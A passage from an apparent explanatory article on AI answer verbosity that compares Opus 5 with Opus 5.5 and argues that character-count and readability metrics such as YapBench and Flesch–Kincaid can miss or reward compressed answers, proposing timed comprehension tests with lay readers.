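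Opus 5 may have both faults. It used more of the difficult features than Opus 5.5, and three of its five coding sessions ended early because its replies reached a limit on total text, which no other model reached. Anthropic also found that Opus 5's answers tended to be longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm.

Common measures of over-answering can miss compression or even reward it. YapBench counts characters beyond a baseline, so the compressed answer about the phone would show no excess. The Flesch–Kincaid formula gives that answer a grade of about 7.4 and the plain one about 8.5, so the compressed answer looks easier. A better test would be to show each answer to people who don't know the subject, time their reading, and ask them to explain in their own words why the phone gets warm.
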